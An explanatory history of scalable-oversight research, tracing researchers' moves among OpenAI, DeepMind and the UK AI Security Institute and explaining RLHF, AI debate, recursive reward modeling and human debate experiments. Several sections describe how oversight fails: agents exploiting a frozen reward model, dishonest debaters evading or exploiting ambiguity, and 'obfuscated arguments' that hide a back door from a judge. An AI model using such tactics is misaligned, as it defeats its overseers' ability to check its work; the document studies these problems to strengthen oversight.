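# How oversight researchers moved between OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and what the moves changed

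## The people, the organisations and the problem they worked on

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot evaluate well unaided. Much of the early work came from two companies, OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London. Since 2024 a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has also worked on it. The field began with a handful of researchers, several of whom changed employers more than once. Geoffrey Irving, who came up with the debate method, has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, AISI and, since 2026, a nonprofit called Resolution. Jan Leike, first author of the recursive reward modeling proposal, went from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, a rival AI company. These moves raise the questions of whether the researchers took their ideas with them, and whether each group's priorities changed as a result or would have changed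 anyway.

### Grading work that the grader cannot check

Suppose an AI system writes a twenty-thousand-line program and an engineer has an afternoon to grade it. She can run it on some inputs and read a few of the files, but she will probably miss a fault that appears only on rare inputs or a well-hidden back door. A mathematician grading a two-hundred-page proof has much the same problem, since every line can look fine while one of them is wrong. If a developer trains the system to earn high grades from these two people, the training favours work that looks right to them, whether or not it is right.

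Developers use such grades to train systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, outlined the procedure to Filan (2021), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. People first judge a sample of outputs, usually by saying which of two they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgments to score outputs that nobody has looked at. The developer trains the system to earn high scores from the reward model, and collects new human judgments during training because the outputs change as the system improves. The method is appealing because people only have to say whether they got what they wanted, without having to spell it out, as TIME explained in a profile of Paul Christiano, one of the method's main architects.

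A reward model saves the graders a lot of reading, but it is no better than they are at judging whether a program is safe. If the engineer would have missed the back door, there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on her grades to catch it. Irving compared this to the board game Go when Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2026. He said that a Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength picks up tricks that work on that opponent, then loses horribly to a strong one. He had noticed the same decline in his own play after too many games against weak amateurs. A stronger Go player can expose these bad habits, but there may be nobody available to find the equivalent flaws in the two-hundred-page proof.

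On his website, Leike describes the problem as training systems to follow human intent on tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly. Irving described the difficulty more specifically in a 2022 interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022). A model might base an answer on 100 terabytes of text, and the full explanation would be far too large for anyone to read. Researchers therefore need a procedure that picks out the small part of the explanation that matters most, so that checking it gives good grounds for trusting the answer.

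Irving separated this from the question of whether a model will try to explain itself honestly. Christiano's work on "eliciting latent knowledge", meaning getting a model to report what it knows, mainly addresses that question of honesty. Irving argued that solving it alone would produce models that do not deceive people in basic ways but still cannot convey a complicated reason for what they do. In his own work, Irving mostly assumed that models would roughly cooperate, and asked how much a person could then learn from them. He acknowledged that this was a large assumption, and thought a full solution would need both kinds of work.

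Two early proposals recur throughout this history. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, and usually knows less than the debaters. Debate therefore depends on the judge recognising the better case even when the judge could not have worked out the answer alone. The same year, Leike and five co-authors proposed recursive reward modeling, in which assistants trained with reward models help people judge the next, harder task, and developers repeat the step.

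In the same 2022 interview, Filan asked Irving whether this work was just capabilities research. Irving mostly accepted the worry. An algorithm that turns a weak human signal into good performance on a hard task makes the AI system more powerful as well as easier to supervise. But he argued that human understanding has to keep pace with the systems, and that he saw no way to achieve this without some gain in capability. The overlap between oversight and capabilities research gives a company a commercial reason to employ oversight researchers, so their arrival is weaker evidence that the company cares more about safety.

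### What the three organisations could offer

At OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei developed safety methods in which people and machines discuss a problem. At first they could study these methods through thought experiments or toy mathematical models. Irving told Filan that they eventually needed real language models to find out whether any of the methods worked. From then on, the experiments a researcher could run depended on which organisation employed them.

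OpenAI could offer researchers frontier models, the most capable of their day, and close contact with the people building them. In his talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) divided the organisation's work into capability, safety and policy. His group, the Reflection team, worked on aligning language models. OpenAI has had a new legal structure since October 2025, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a company called OpenAI Group PBC and holds a significant stake in it.

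DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023, had large models of its own and could offer computing power on Google's scale. Irving described his work there as scaling up models and then tuning them for safety algorithms. Most of it concerned language, though his team had also begun to work with models such as Flamingo, which also handle images. Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, supported oversight research. He co-wrote the 2018 reward modeling paper and an earlier paper on learning from human preferences, and Barnes was his research assistant before she went to OpenAI.

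AISI could offer access to policy. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023, and became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, reported in *Third progress report* that it had taken on 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* later put the technical staff at roughly 100.

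The institute's first large project was testing companies' models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Nine companies had agreed at the summit to work with governments on tests before and after release. AISI doesn't train frontier models, so its researchers depend on such agreements for access to much of what they examine.

Irving told Reed that working at AISI brought oversight researchers closer to national security agencies and to policy, and got them a hearing from other governments. He said foreign officials took more notice of nonprofits' research when AISI presented it alongside its own than they would have if the nonprofits had presented it alone. He was hardly neutral, since he used the same interview to urge more safety researchers to leave companies for government. In *Reflections on AISI*, though, Irving (2026) wrote that a company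 is the easiest place to do research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models.

Government access is unstable in its own ways. The department that originally housed AISI no longer exists, and the institute has a new director, Henry de Zoete, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

### Who moved, and when

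The table covers the main figures and a few others whose moves are relevant to oversight or AISI. Several smaller organisations also appear in it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that Christiano founded for theoretical work. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests what AI models can do. The US AI Safety Institute, the American government's counterpart to AISI, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

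| Person | From | To | Date | Role after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain | OpenAI | 2017 | Led the Reflection team |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | DeepMind | About the second half of 2019 | Led the Scalable Alignment team |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | AISI | Left December 2023, started April 2024 | Research Director, then Chief Scientist |
| Geoffrey Irving | AISI | Resolution | 2026 | Co-founder and chief scientist |
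| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI | 2021 | Alignment research; later co-led the Superalignment team |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 | Co-leads the Alignment Science team |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | ARC | Left January 2021, ran ARC from March 2021 | Founder |
| Paul Christiano | ARC | US AI Safety Institute | By January 2025 | Head of AI safety; later senior technical adviser at CAISI |
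| Paul Christiano | CAISI (post retained) | OpenAI Foundation board | September 2026 | Board member; Safety and Security Committee |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Anthropic | About the end of 2020 | Chief executive |
| Beth Barnes | DeepMind | OpenAI | By late 2019 | Researcher, including on debate |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | METR | Between April 2021 and July 2024 | Founder and chief executive |
| Mia (Amelia) Glaese | DeepMind | OpenAI | 2022 or later | Vice President of Research |
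| Jade Leung | OpenAI | AISI | By February 2024 | Safety specialist |
| David Krueger | Academia | AISI and its predecessor | 2023; returning by February 2024 | Helped to set up the institute |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | METR | 2024 | Member of technical staff |
| Ollie Matthews | AISI | OpenAI | Between 2024 and 2026 | Alignment team |

Irving says he left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024, after some months off. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, from February 2024, calls him a current DeepMind employee. Hogarth had just announced the appointment, on 5 February, and a reporter could easily have mistaken Irving's last employer for his current one. Irving's own dates are more reliable, so AISI's output before April 2024 is little evidence of what he brought to it.

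His departure from OpenAI is harder to date, but the evidence suggests the second half of 2019, though not which month. He gave his *Safety at OpenAI* talk on 24 April 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, names him among the four main researchers on a project that OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team ran in the second half of that year. UKTN reports that he spent two years at the company, and he told Reed that he arrived in the summer of 2017.

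Christiano's dates are firmer because he gives the months himself in *AI alignment*, a page on his website. Sources differ on his latest position. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement more precisely describes him as a full member of the nonprofit's board and a non-voting observer on the company's. He is keeping his government post, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

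Barnes's and Glaese's moves can only be dated to within a range. Barnes was still at OpenAI when Filan interviewed her in April 2021, and was running research at METR by the time of Filan (2024), *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Glaese published with Irving in 2022, while Irving was at DeepMind. Buteau describes her as leading OpenAI's teams on model alignment and human data in *Lessons from Mia Glaese*, a secondhand profile.

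This section includes less familiar people because they complicate a story about two or three famous ones. Krueger co-authored the recursive reward modeling paper and spent six months helping to build AISI before Irving, the best-known advocate of the other proposal, started there. Saunders worked on scalable oversight at OpenAI before joining METR, according to ARC Evals' *William Saunders*. Matthews left AISI's control team for OpenAI, the opposite direction from Leung, according to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

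A list of employers also leaves out much of the contact between organisations. According to his website, Christiano advised the UK institute and served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while he was running ARC. In 2017, when Leike was at DeepMind and Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, the three published a paper together on learning from human preferences.

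## 2017 to 2018: one joint paper and two proposals

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the joint paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who thanked both companies for encouraging the collaboration. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score. Video games supply one, but nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg, and a robot trained on a careless formula may score well while scrambling the egg badly. The researchers instead derived the score from human preferences.

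The method is RLHF, with three processes running side by side:

1. An agent plays a game or controls a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. At first the reward model is little better than a guess.
2. The system cuts the agent's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that they can't tell.
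3. The system adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far. The agent then carries on training with the updated scores.

The third step has to turn "this clip is better" into numbers. Let R(A) be the total reward that the model gives to clip A, adding up its scores for every moment in the clip. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

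If the totals are equal, the prediction is 50%. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, it is about 73%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. A tie counts half for each clip, and the system discards "can't tell" answers. The authors also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired rater sometimes clicks the wrong clip however obvious the choice is.

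To test the method, the researchers hid the real score from the agent and used it only to measure how well the agent did. On eight simulated-robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons per task, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, the results were less consistent. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human labels than ordinary reinforcement learning did with the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between games don't mean much.

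In the best-known result, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat, though there was no real score to compare its performance with. In the Atari experiments, they estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, which made human feedback cheap enough to use with the reinforcement learning systems of the day.

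The researchers had to keep collecting labels during training, though. When they collected them all at the beginning, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and it received no new comparisons to correct it.

The method also requires a person who can tell which clip is better. Most people can recognise a backflip even if they can't do one, but the engineer with the twenty-thousand-line program may not recognise the safe version. In 2018, researchers at each company proposed a way to help people make such judgements.

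### How OpenAI arrived at debate

Irving was the first author of OpenAI's proposal, but the group was working on the problem before he joined. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when he arrived in 2017, Christiano was already writing down schemes that used language and reasoning to break problems into parts. That summer Christiano and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, tried RLHF on language without success. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also influenced the group. It combines learned estimates of which moves are good with an explicit search through possible games, and Irving said its success made the group more willing to design safety methods around models that reason in a similar way.

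These are memories from nine years later, but the papers of the time support them. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they had found debate while trying to understand amplification, Christiano's approach. In amplification, a person facing a question too big for her splits it into smaller questions, has an AI system answer those, and combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, so that next time it can handle harder sub-questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering with access to a model M, and the procedure repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

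The full amplification paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), came out five months after the debate paper. It reported that the method could learn complex behaviour efficiently in algorithmic environments, which are very different from open questions in ordinary language. Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote the debate paper. Outside OpenAI, the research organisation Ought was working on "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a hard task into manageable pieces. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as closely related to debate. Something like debate might well have appeared without Irving, although it might not have taken the form of a contest.

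### The debate game

Each debater first states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers can train the system by having it play against copies of itself, as DeepMind did with Go.

Neither side has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the argument. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the authors suggested using a reward model for most of the judging, as in the 2017 paper.

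Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought about the passport, and now knows enough to decide.

Alice and Bob never compare the beaches. A full case for Bali would include every point, every reply and every reply to a reply, and this tree of arguments would soon be far too large to read. A debate follows one path through the tree, with each debater picking the branch that most helps their side at each step. If both debaters are strong, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about two Go professionals by watching them play one game, even without understanding the moves.

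The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If Bob can always expose Alice's lies in a way the judge accepts, lying loses and training pushes both debaters towards honesty. But training rewards any lies that are easy to tell and very hard to refute. Irving and colleagues left the claim to be tested by experiment, and OpenAI later found a troublesome kind of lie, the obfuscated argument, in experiments with people.

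### The complexity argument

The paper also has a mathematical argument for why a weak judge might be enough. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for whether a calculation is practical.

Without help, the judge can answer only the questions it can work out itself, which make up the class P. If one AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check, which make up the class NP. If a second system attacks the solution, the judge can answer questions of the form "is there a proposal x that survives every objection y?" Each extra turn adds another layer of proposal and objection.

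If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead a suitable judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, so in theory adding a second debater greatly expands the range of problems the judge can decide.

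In a debate over how many prime numbers are below 1,000, the judge has to check only one number. There are 168, but suppose Alice says 169. She must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true figures are 95 and 73, and hers have to add up to 169, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it in two, and Bob points again. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime and declares a winner. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate takes only about n rounds. Alice does best by giving the true count at the start, because Bob then has no error to point to.

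The theorem assumes ideal players. The judge never makes a mistake, and the designer can choose a judging program to suit the problem, which nobody can do with a human judge. Both debaters also have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and for very large numbers no real system could work that out in time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this last problem and gives protocols in which the honest side can win with limited computing time.

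Irving and colleagues called the argument an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does establish that a judge can be far weaker than the debaters without making the method hopeless, but it does not show whether a person can fill the judge's role.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018 dialogue models were too weak for a proper debate in ordinary language, so the authors tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with a neural network as the judge. They first trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen lit pixels. It got 59.4% right with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

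In the game, both debaters could see the whole image, but the judge could see only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one, and neither could change their answer afterwards. They then took turns revealing pixels, up to a total of six or four, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 possible continuations before each move, with full access to the judge during the search.

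| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last column is a tougher test than it may look, because the authors tried all nine possible lies for every image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. The gap between the last two columns shows how much commitment matters, since a liar who can switch from "it's an 8" to "it's a 9" halfway through is much harder to beat.

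Still, MNIST is an easy test for debate. A debater could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, whereas a debater using words can invent facts. The baseline used pixels picked at random, so some of the improvement may come just from having someone who knows the answer choose the evidence. The experiment also had no human judge, so it did not test how people cope with a persuasive liar.

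The group built a website where people could play a similar game. Two players see a photo of a cat or a dog, argue about which it is, and may each reveal one pixel to a judge who cannot see the photo. In one sample argument, Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. The group reported that lying was extremely difficult, but these games were informal, and the group left proper trials for later.

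### Recursive reward modeling at DeepMind

Six months after the debate paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out DeepMind's approach. It started from the 2017 method and depended on two assumptions, that a model can learn what people want accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging the result is easier than producing it. If the second assumption were false, people could not use reward modeling to train a system to do things that they can't do themselves.

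One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. Judging its novels directly would be very slow, because someone would have to read a whole novel for every piece of feedback. Recursive reward modeling first trains an assistant on smaller jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar, tracking how the characters develop and assessing how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can judge whether the assistant does them well. Ordinary reward modeling is enough for this stage.

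Developers then train the novelist. It writes a draft, the assistant reports on the draft, and a person uses the reports to give feedback. A reward model learns from that feedback and supplies the reward for the training. Each time developers repeat the step on a broader task, the person does a smaller share of the checking. Leike and his co-authors compared this to a company where managers assess their own staff and are assessed on how their teams perform.

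The assistant's reports have to cover everything that matters. If none of them deals with plagiarism, the novelist can copy other books without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent break the judging into parts and another look for missing parts. They were also unsure whether small mistakes by one assistant would lead to bigger mistakes in the next system. They argued that if developers could keep those errors within bounds, the safety of the whole chain would follow, much like a proof by induction. People train the first system directly, and each well-behaved system then helps to produce the next.

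They supported the second assumption with a comparison to complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. It is less clear that this carries over to the engineer's program, where a back door might take longer to find than it took to write. They noted that a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard to judge as to produce, and proposed asking for an explanation as well, which helps only if the explanation is easier to check.

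The paper did not test the recursion. The closest evidence came from a 2018 study, another collaboration between the two companies, that used ordinary reward modeling on nine Atari games. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) lists Leike and Legg from DeepMind and Irving and Amodei from OpenAI among the study's authors. The learned reward followed the real score closely in some games, such as Hero, and poorly in others, such as Private Eye. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it, the model's reward kept rising while the agent's real score collapsed. Leike and his co-authors called this kind of exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling, and they presented their paper as a list of questions to investigate rather than a finished plan.

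### Who helps the judge

The two proposals give the engineer different kinds of help in checking the program. In a debate, her helper is a system about as capable as the one that wrote the program. It is rewarded for beating that system, and pointing out a back door is a good way to win. In recursive reward modeling, she gets assistants that developers have already trained on easier jobs, perhaps explaining individual functions or writing tests. These assistants have no incentive to dispute sound code, but they may also be too weak to notice a clever back door.

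Debate has the stronger theoretical guarantee. Its theorem covers a huge class of problems, provided that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no errors. With human judges, debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a lie and training gets close to perfect play. Irving and colleagues worried about both conditions, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and the debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies and then start lying again.

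The only support for recursive reward modeling is the conditional argument by induction. That argument depends on people being able to divide the judging into easier parts without leaving out anything important, and on errors staying small from one step to the next. Neither condition requires an assistant to win an argument in front of a person, which is an advantage if people turn out to be easy to persuade. But the engineer has to trust the assistants' reports, and the basic setup rewards no one for showing that a report is wrong.

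The two approaches overlapped. Leike and his co-authors described theirs as a form of amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation, and they borrowed the complexity analogy from the debate paper. They also allowed for all the agents to be copies of one system playing against each other, which is close to debate. Leike had commented on early versions of the debate paper, and Christiano, Irving and Amodei gave detailed feedback on the reward modeling paper. By the end of 2018, each company had people who knew the other's proposal well, so if one of these ideas later appeared at the other company, a new hire would be only one possible explanation.

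Leike and colleagues still doubted whether honesty would keep its advantage in debates on questions where the facts are hard to check, and whether people could judge fairly when the debaters were better than they were at persuasion and deception. Answering either question would take experiments with human judges.

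## 2019 to 2020: Irving leaves OpenAI and the debate experiments continue

At the start of 2019, nobody could test debate properly because language models were not yet good enough to argue. Irving's Reflection team at OpenAI responded by training language models on human feedback, so that it could eventually try its safety methods on real models, and by running debates in which people played every part.

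### The bet on language

Irving told 80,000 Hours that in early 2019 he wrote a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI", which he had promised Dario Amodei in 2018. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. He argued that text on the internet contains many ways of reasoning, some good and some bad, and that a model picks up both kinds as it learns to predict the text. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the good ones and remove the rest, and Irving didn't think anything else would have to come from outside language.

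He said that other people at OpenAI had similar ideas. He was describing the memo seven years later, after companies had built reasoning models in much this way, so his summary may be tidier than the memo was. He admitted he had expected such models sooner.

The team's early work on language models, including the 2019 paper *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, concentrated on summarising articles. Irving said in AXRP's 2022 interview that judging a summary could require facts from outside the article, although the task had seemed to need only the article itself. A good summary may have to explain jargon that the article leaves unexplained, and in one dataset many of the summaries converted currencies using exchange rates from another web page.

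Irving and Amodei disagreed about how a model would behave once it passed human ability. Irving remembers them sketching the question on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving was less confident, because all the training data would come from tasks at or below human level. Debate matters more to people who share his doubt, because it is meant to keep supplying good judgments on tasks above that level. Irving told this story to explain why he worries more about alignment than the companies do, and it is weak evidence for why he left OpenAI.

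### Replacing the machines with people

In February 2019 Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The paper proposed testing debate with people in place of AI debaters, because strong AI debaters didn't exist yet. These would be social science experiments that required no machine learning. They resembled the "Wizard of Oz" technique used in human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, except that participants would know they were dealing with people.

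Irving and Askell wanted to find out whether the winning strategy in a debate, for a given judge and kind of question, is an honest one. Testing randomly chosen debaters wouldn't answer this, because honesty might win only because most people are out of practice at lying, whereas an AI system trained to win would get all the practice it needed. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some level of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but reinforces the biases of judges below it. They called this only an intuition, and nobody knew whether most people are above or below that level.

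They also set out what a good test question would need. The experimenters have to know the right answer, but the judge must not, and a wrong answer has to sound plausible. The debaters need to know more than the judge does. The full argument should be too long for one debater to write out, and the judge must be able to check some of the facts. The liar shouldn't reveal the lie in ways that a machine wouldn't, such as by hesitating. The cat-and-dog game that the group had built in 2018 fails on this last point, because a judge can ask each player to spend fifteen seconds naming details of the photo, and the liar will usually run out first.

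In an early debate between experts, two debaters argued before a lay judge about whether P and BPP, two classes of computational problems, are probably the same. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest debater. The honest debater got almost no feedback during the debate and so had no chance to clear up the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the experimenters let the judge ask questions throughout. By 2022, Irving regarded keeping the judge silent as an obvious mistake in the original 2018 design.

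Irving and Askell announced on OpenAI's website that the company was starting this research and wanted full-time social scientists for it. Irving hired Barnes to run the human experiments. He then left for DeepMind, probably in the second half of 2019. He told AXRP in 2022 that he was still building up to debate, and that his work at DeepMind continued what he had been doing with Christiano and Amodei.

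### Physics questions and slippery opponents

Suppose a company pays a physicist according to how good her answers sound to a layperson. She has little reason to work hard at getting them right. Barnes and colleagues, who included Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang, wanted rules under which the layperson could reliably get correct answers from experts. If they found such rules, developers could use them to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Failing to find any would be a bad sign for debate.

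The debate questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and melting doesn't change the weight. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, who didn't know the answer, had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

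The group had started with a less demanding test. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged the transcripts. The group wanted to see whether these judges did better than judges with no help, or judges who had read a single explanation. The workers rushed, so the group switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour judging. These judges still couldn't reliably tell who was lying. The group then gave up on measuring small improvements and looked for rules that put a liar at a clear disadvantage. Its members mostly debated among themselves, and each time a dishonest tactic worked, they tried to work out why and changed the rules to stop it.

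The first tactic was evasion. A liar would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question, and the judge would lose track of what was still unanswered. The group responded by dividing the debate into rounds. Each debater made a short argument of a few claims and objected to claims in the other's argument. The next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims, the round after that with one part of that claim, and so on. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

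This made ambiguity more useful to the liar. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The liar could wait to see which half of the argument the opponent attacked and then choose the meaning that protected it.

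The group's answer to this was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't tailor its answer. Software is easy to copy, but for human debaters the group could instead send in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point, or replay the debate from there.

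Barnes and Christiano described several more repairs in *Debate update* (December 2020). One was meant to stop debaters from winning by overstating their confidence. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the liar claims 99.99%. If the judge just rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. So Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favors one debater's estimate over the other's. With natural logarithms, the liar gains about 0.02 points each time the statement is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 cases, that is a gain of about 2 points and a loss of nearly 11, so exaggerating lowers the liar's score. Another repair let the debaters argue about whether the claims support the answer, because an argument can give a false impression even when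 every claim in it is true.

They also became more selective about judges, accepting only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but would not already know the right answer.

Barnes and Christiano mostly gave examples of debates rather than success rates, and Barnes played both sides in at least one debate, so this work was not a controlled trial. The approach was reasonable for finding flaws in a set of rules, since a single lie that nobody can beat reveals one, but it was poorly suited to measuring how often such a flaw would come up.

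### A lie that nobody can locate

The debate in which Barnes played both sides was about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, friction aside, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe must squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was pretty sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

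By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano saw this as a general problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument for it is long, and neither knows which few steps are bad.

For example, suppose the engineer's twenty-thousand-line program consists of 1,024 functions of about twenty lines each, and one of them contains a back door. Alice argues that the program is safe because each function is safe. Bob has seen thousands of compromised programs and can tell by feel that this is another, but he can't explain why or say where the back door is. Alice doesn't know where it is either.

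In each round Bob chooses which half of the remaining functions to dispute. After ten rounds only one function is left, and the engineer reads it. If Bob knew where the back door was, he would win every time, just as he did against the false count of prime numbers. But he has to guess at every round, so his chance of arriving at the right function is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

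Alice wins the other 1,023 times, and training would reward her for it.

If the rules were changed so that Bob could win by raising serious doubts about a long argument, he could also win by lying. Suppose a program has no back door, and Alice defends it truthfully with the same 1,024 claims. Bob falsely says that there is a back door somewhere but that he can't say where. The engineer hears what she heard before, and the function she reads is again fine, so she can't tell the two cases apart. Siding with Bob would let a liar defeat any long argument, however sound, while siding with Alice would let a liar defend any program whose back door is hard enough to find.

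Reading a function at random barely helps her. If she starts out at 50-50 and the function is fine, the chance that the program is clean rises to about 50.02%. For a 90% chance of finding the back door, she would have to read 922 functions. At ten minutes each, that would take over 150 hours, so she might as well read the whole program and skip the debate. But if a false conclusion needed a hundred bad functions to support it, about two dozen random checks would probably find one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few of them, but they believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

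A liar can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false answer F, the liar picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both that A is true and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is (in formal logic, "if A then F" counts as true whenever A is false). The liar then defends each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

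Barnes and Christiano thought they could build something similar for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look reassuringly different. They wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. On the most disputed of the final steps, one side put the probability at about 100% and the other at 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

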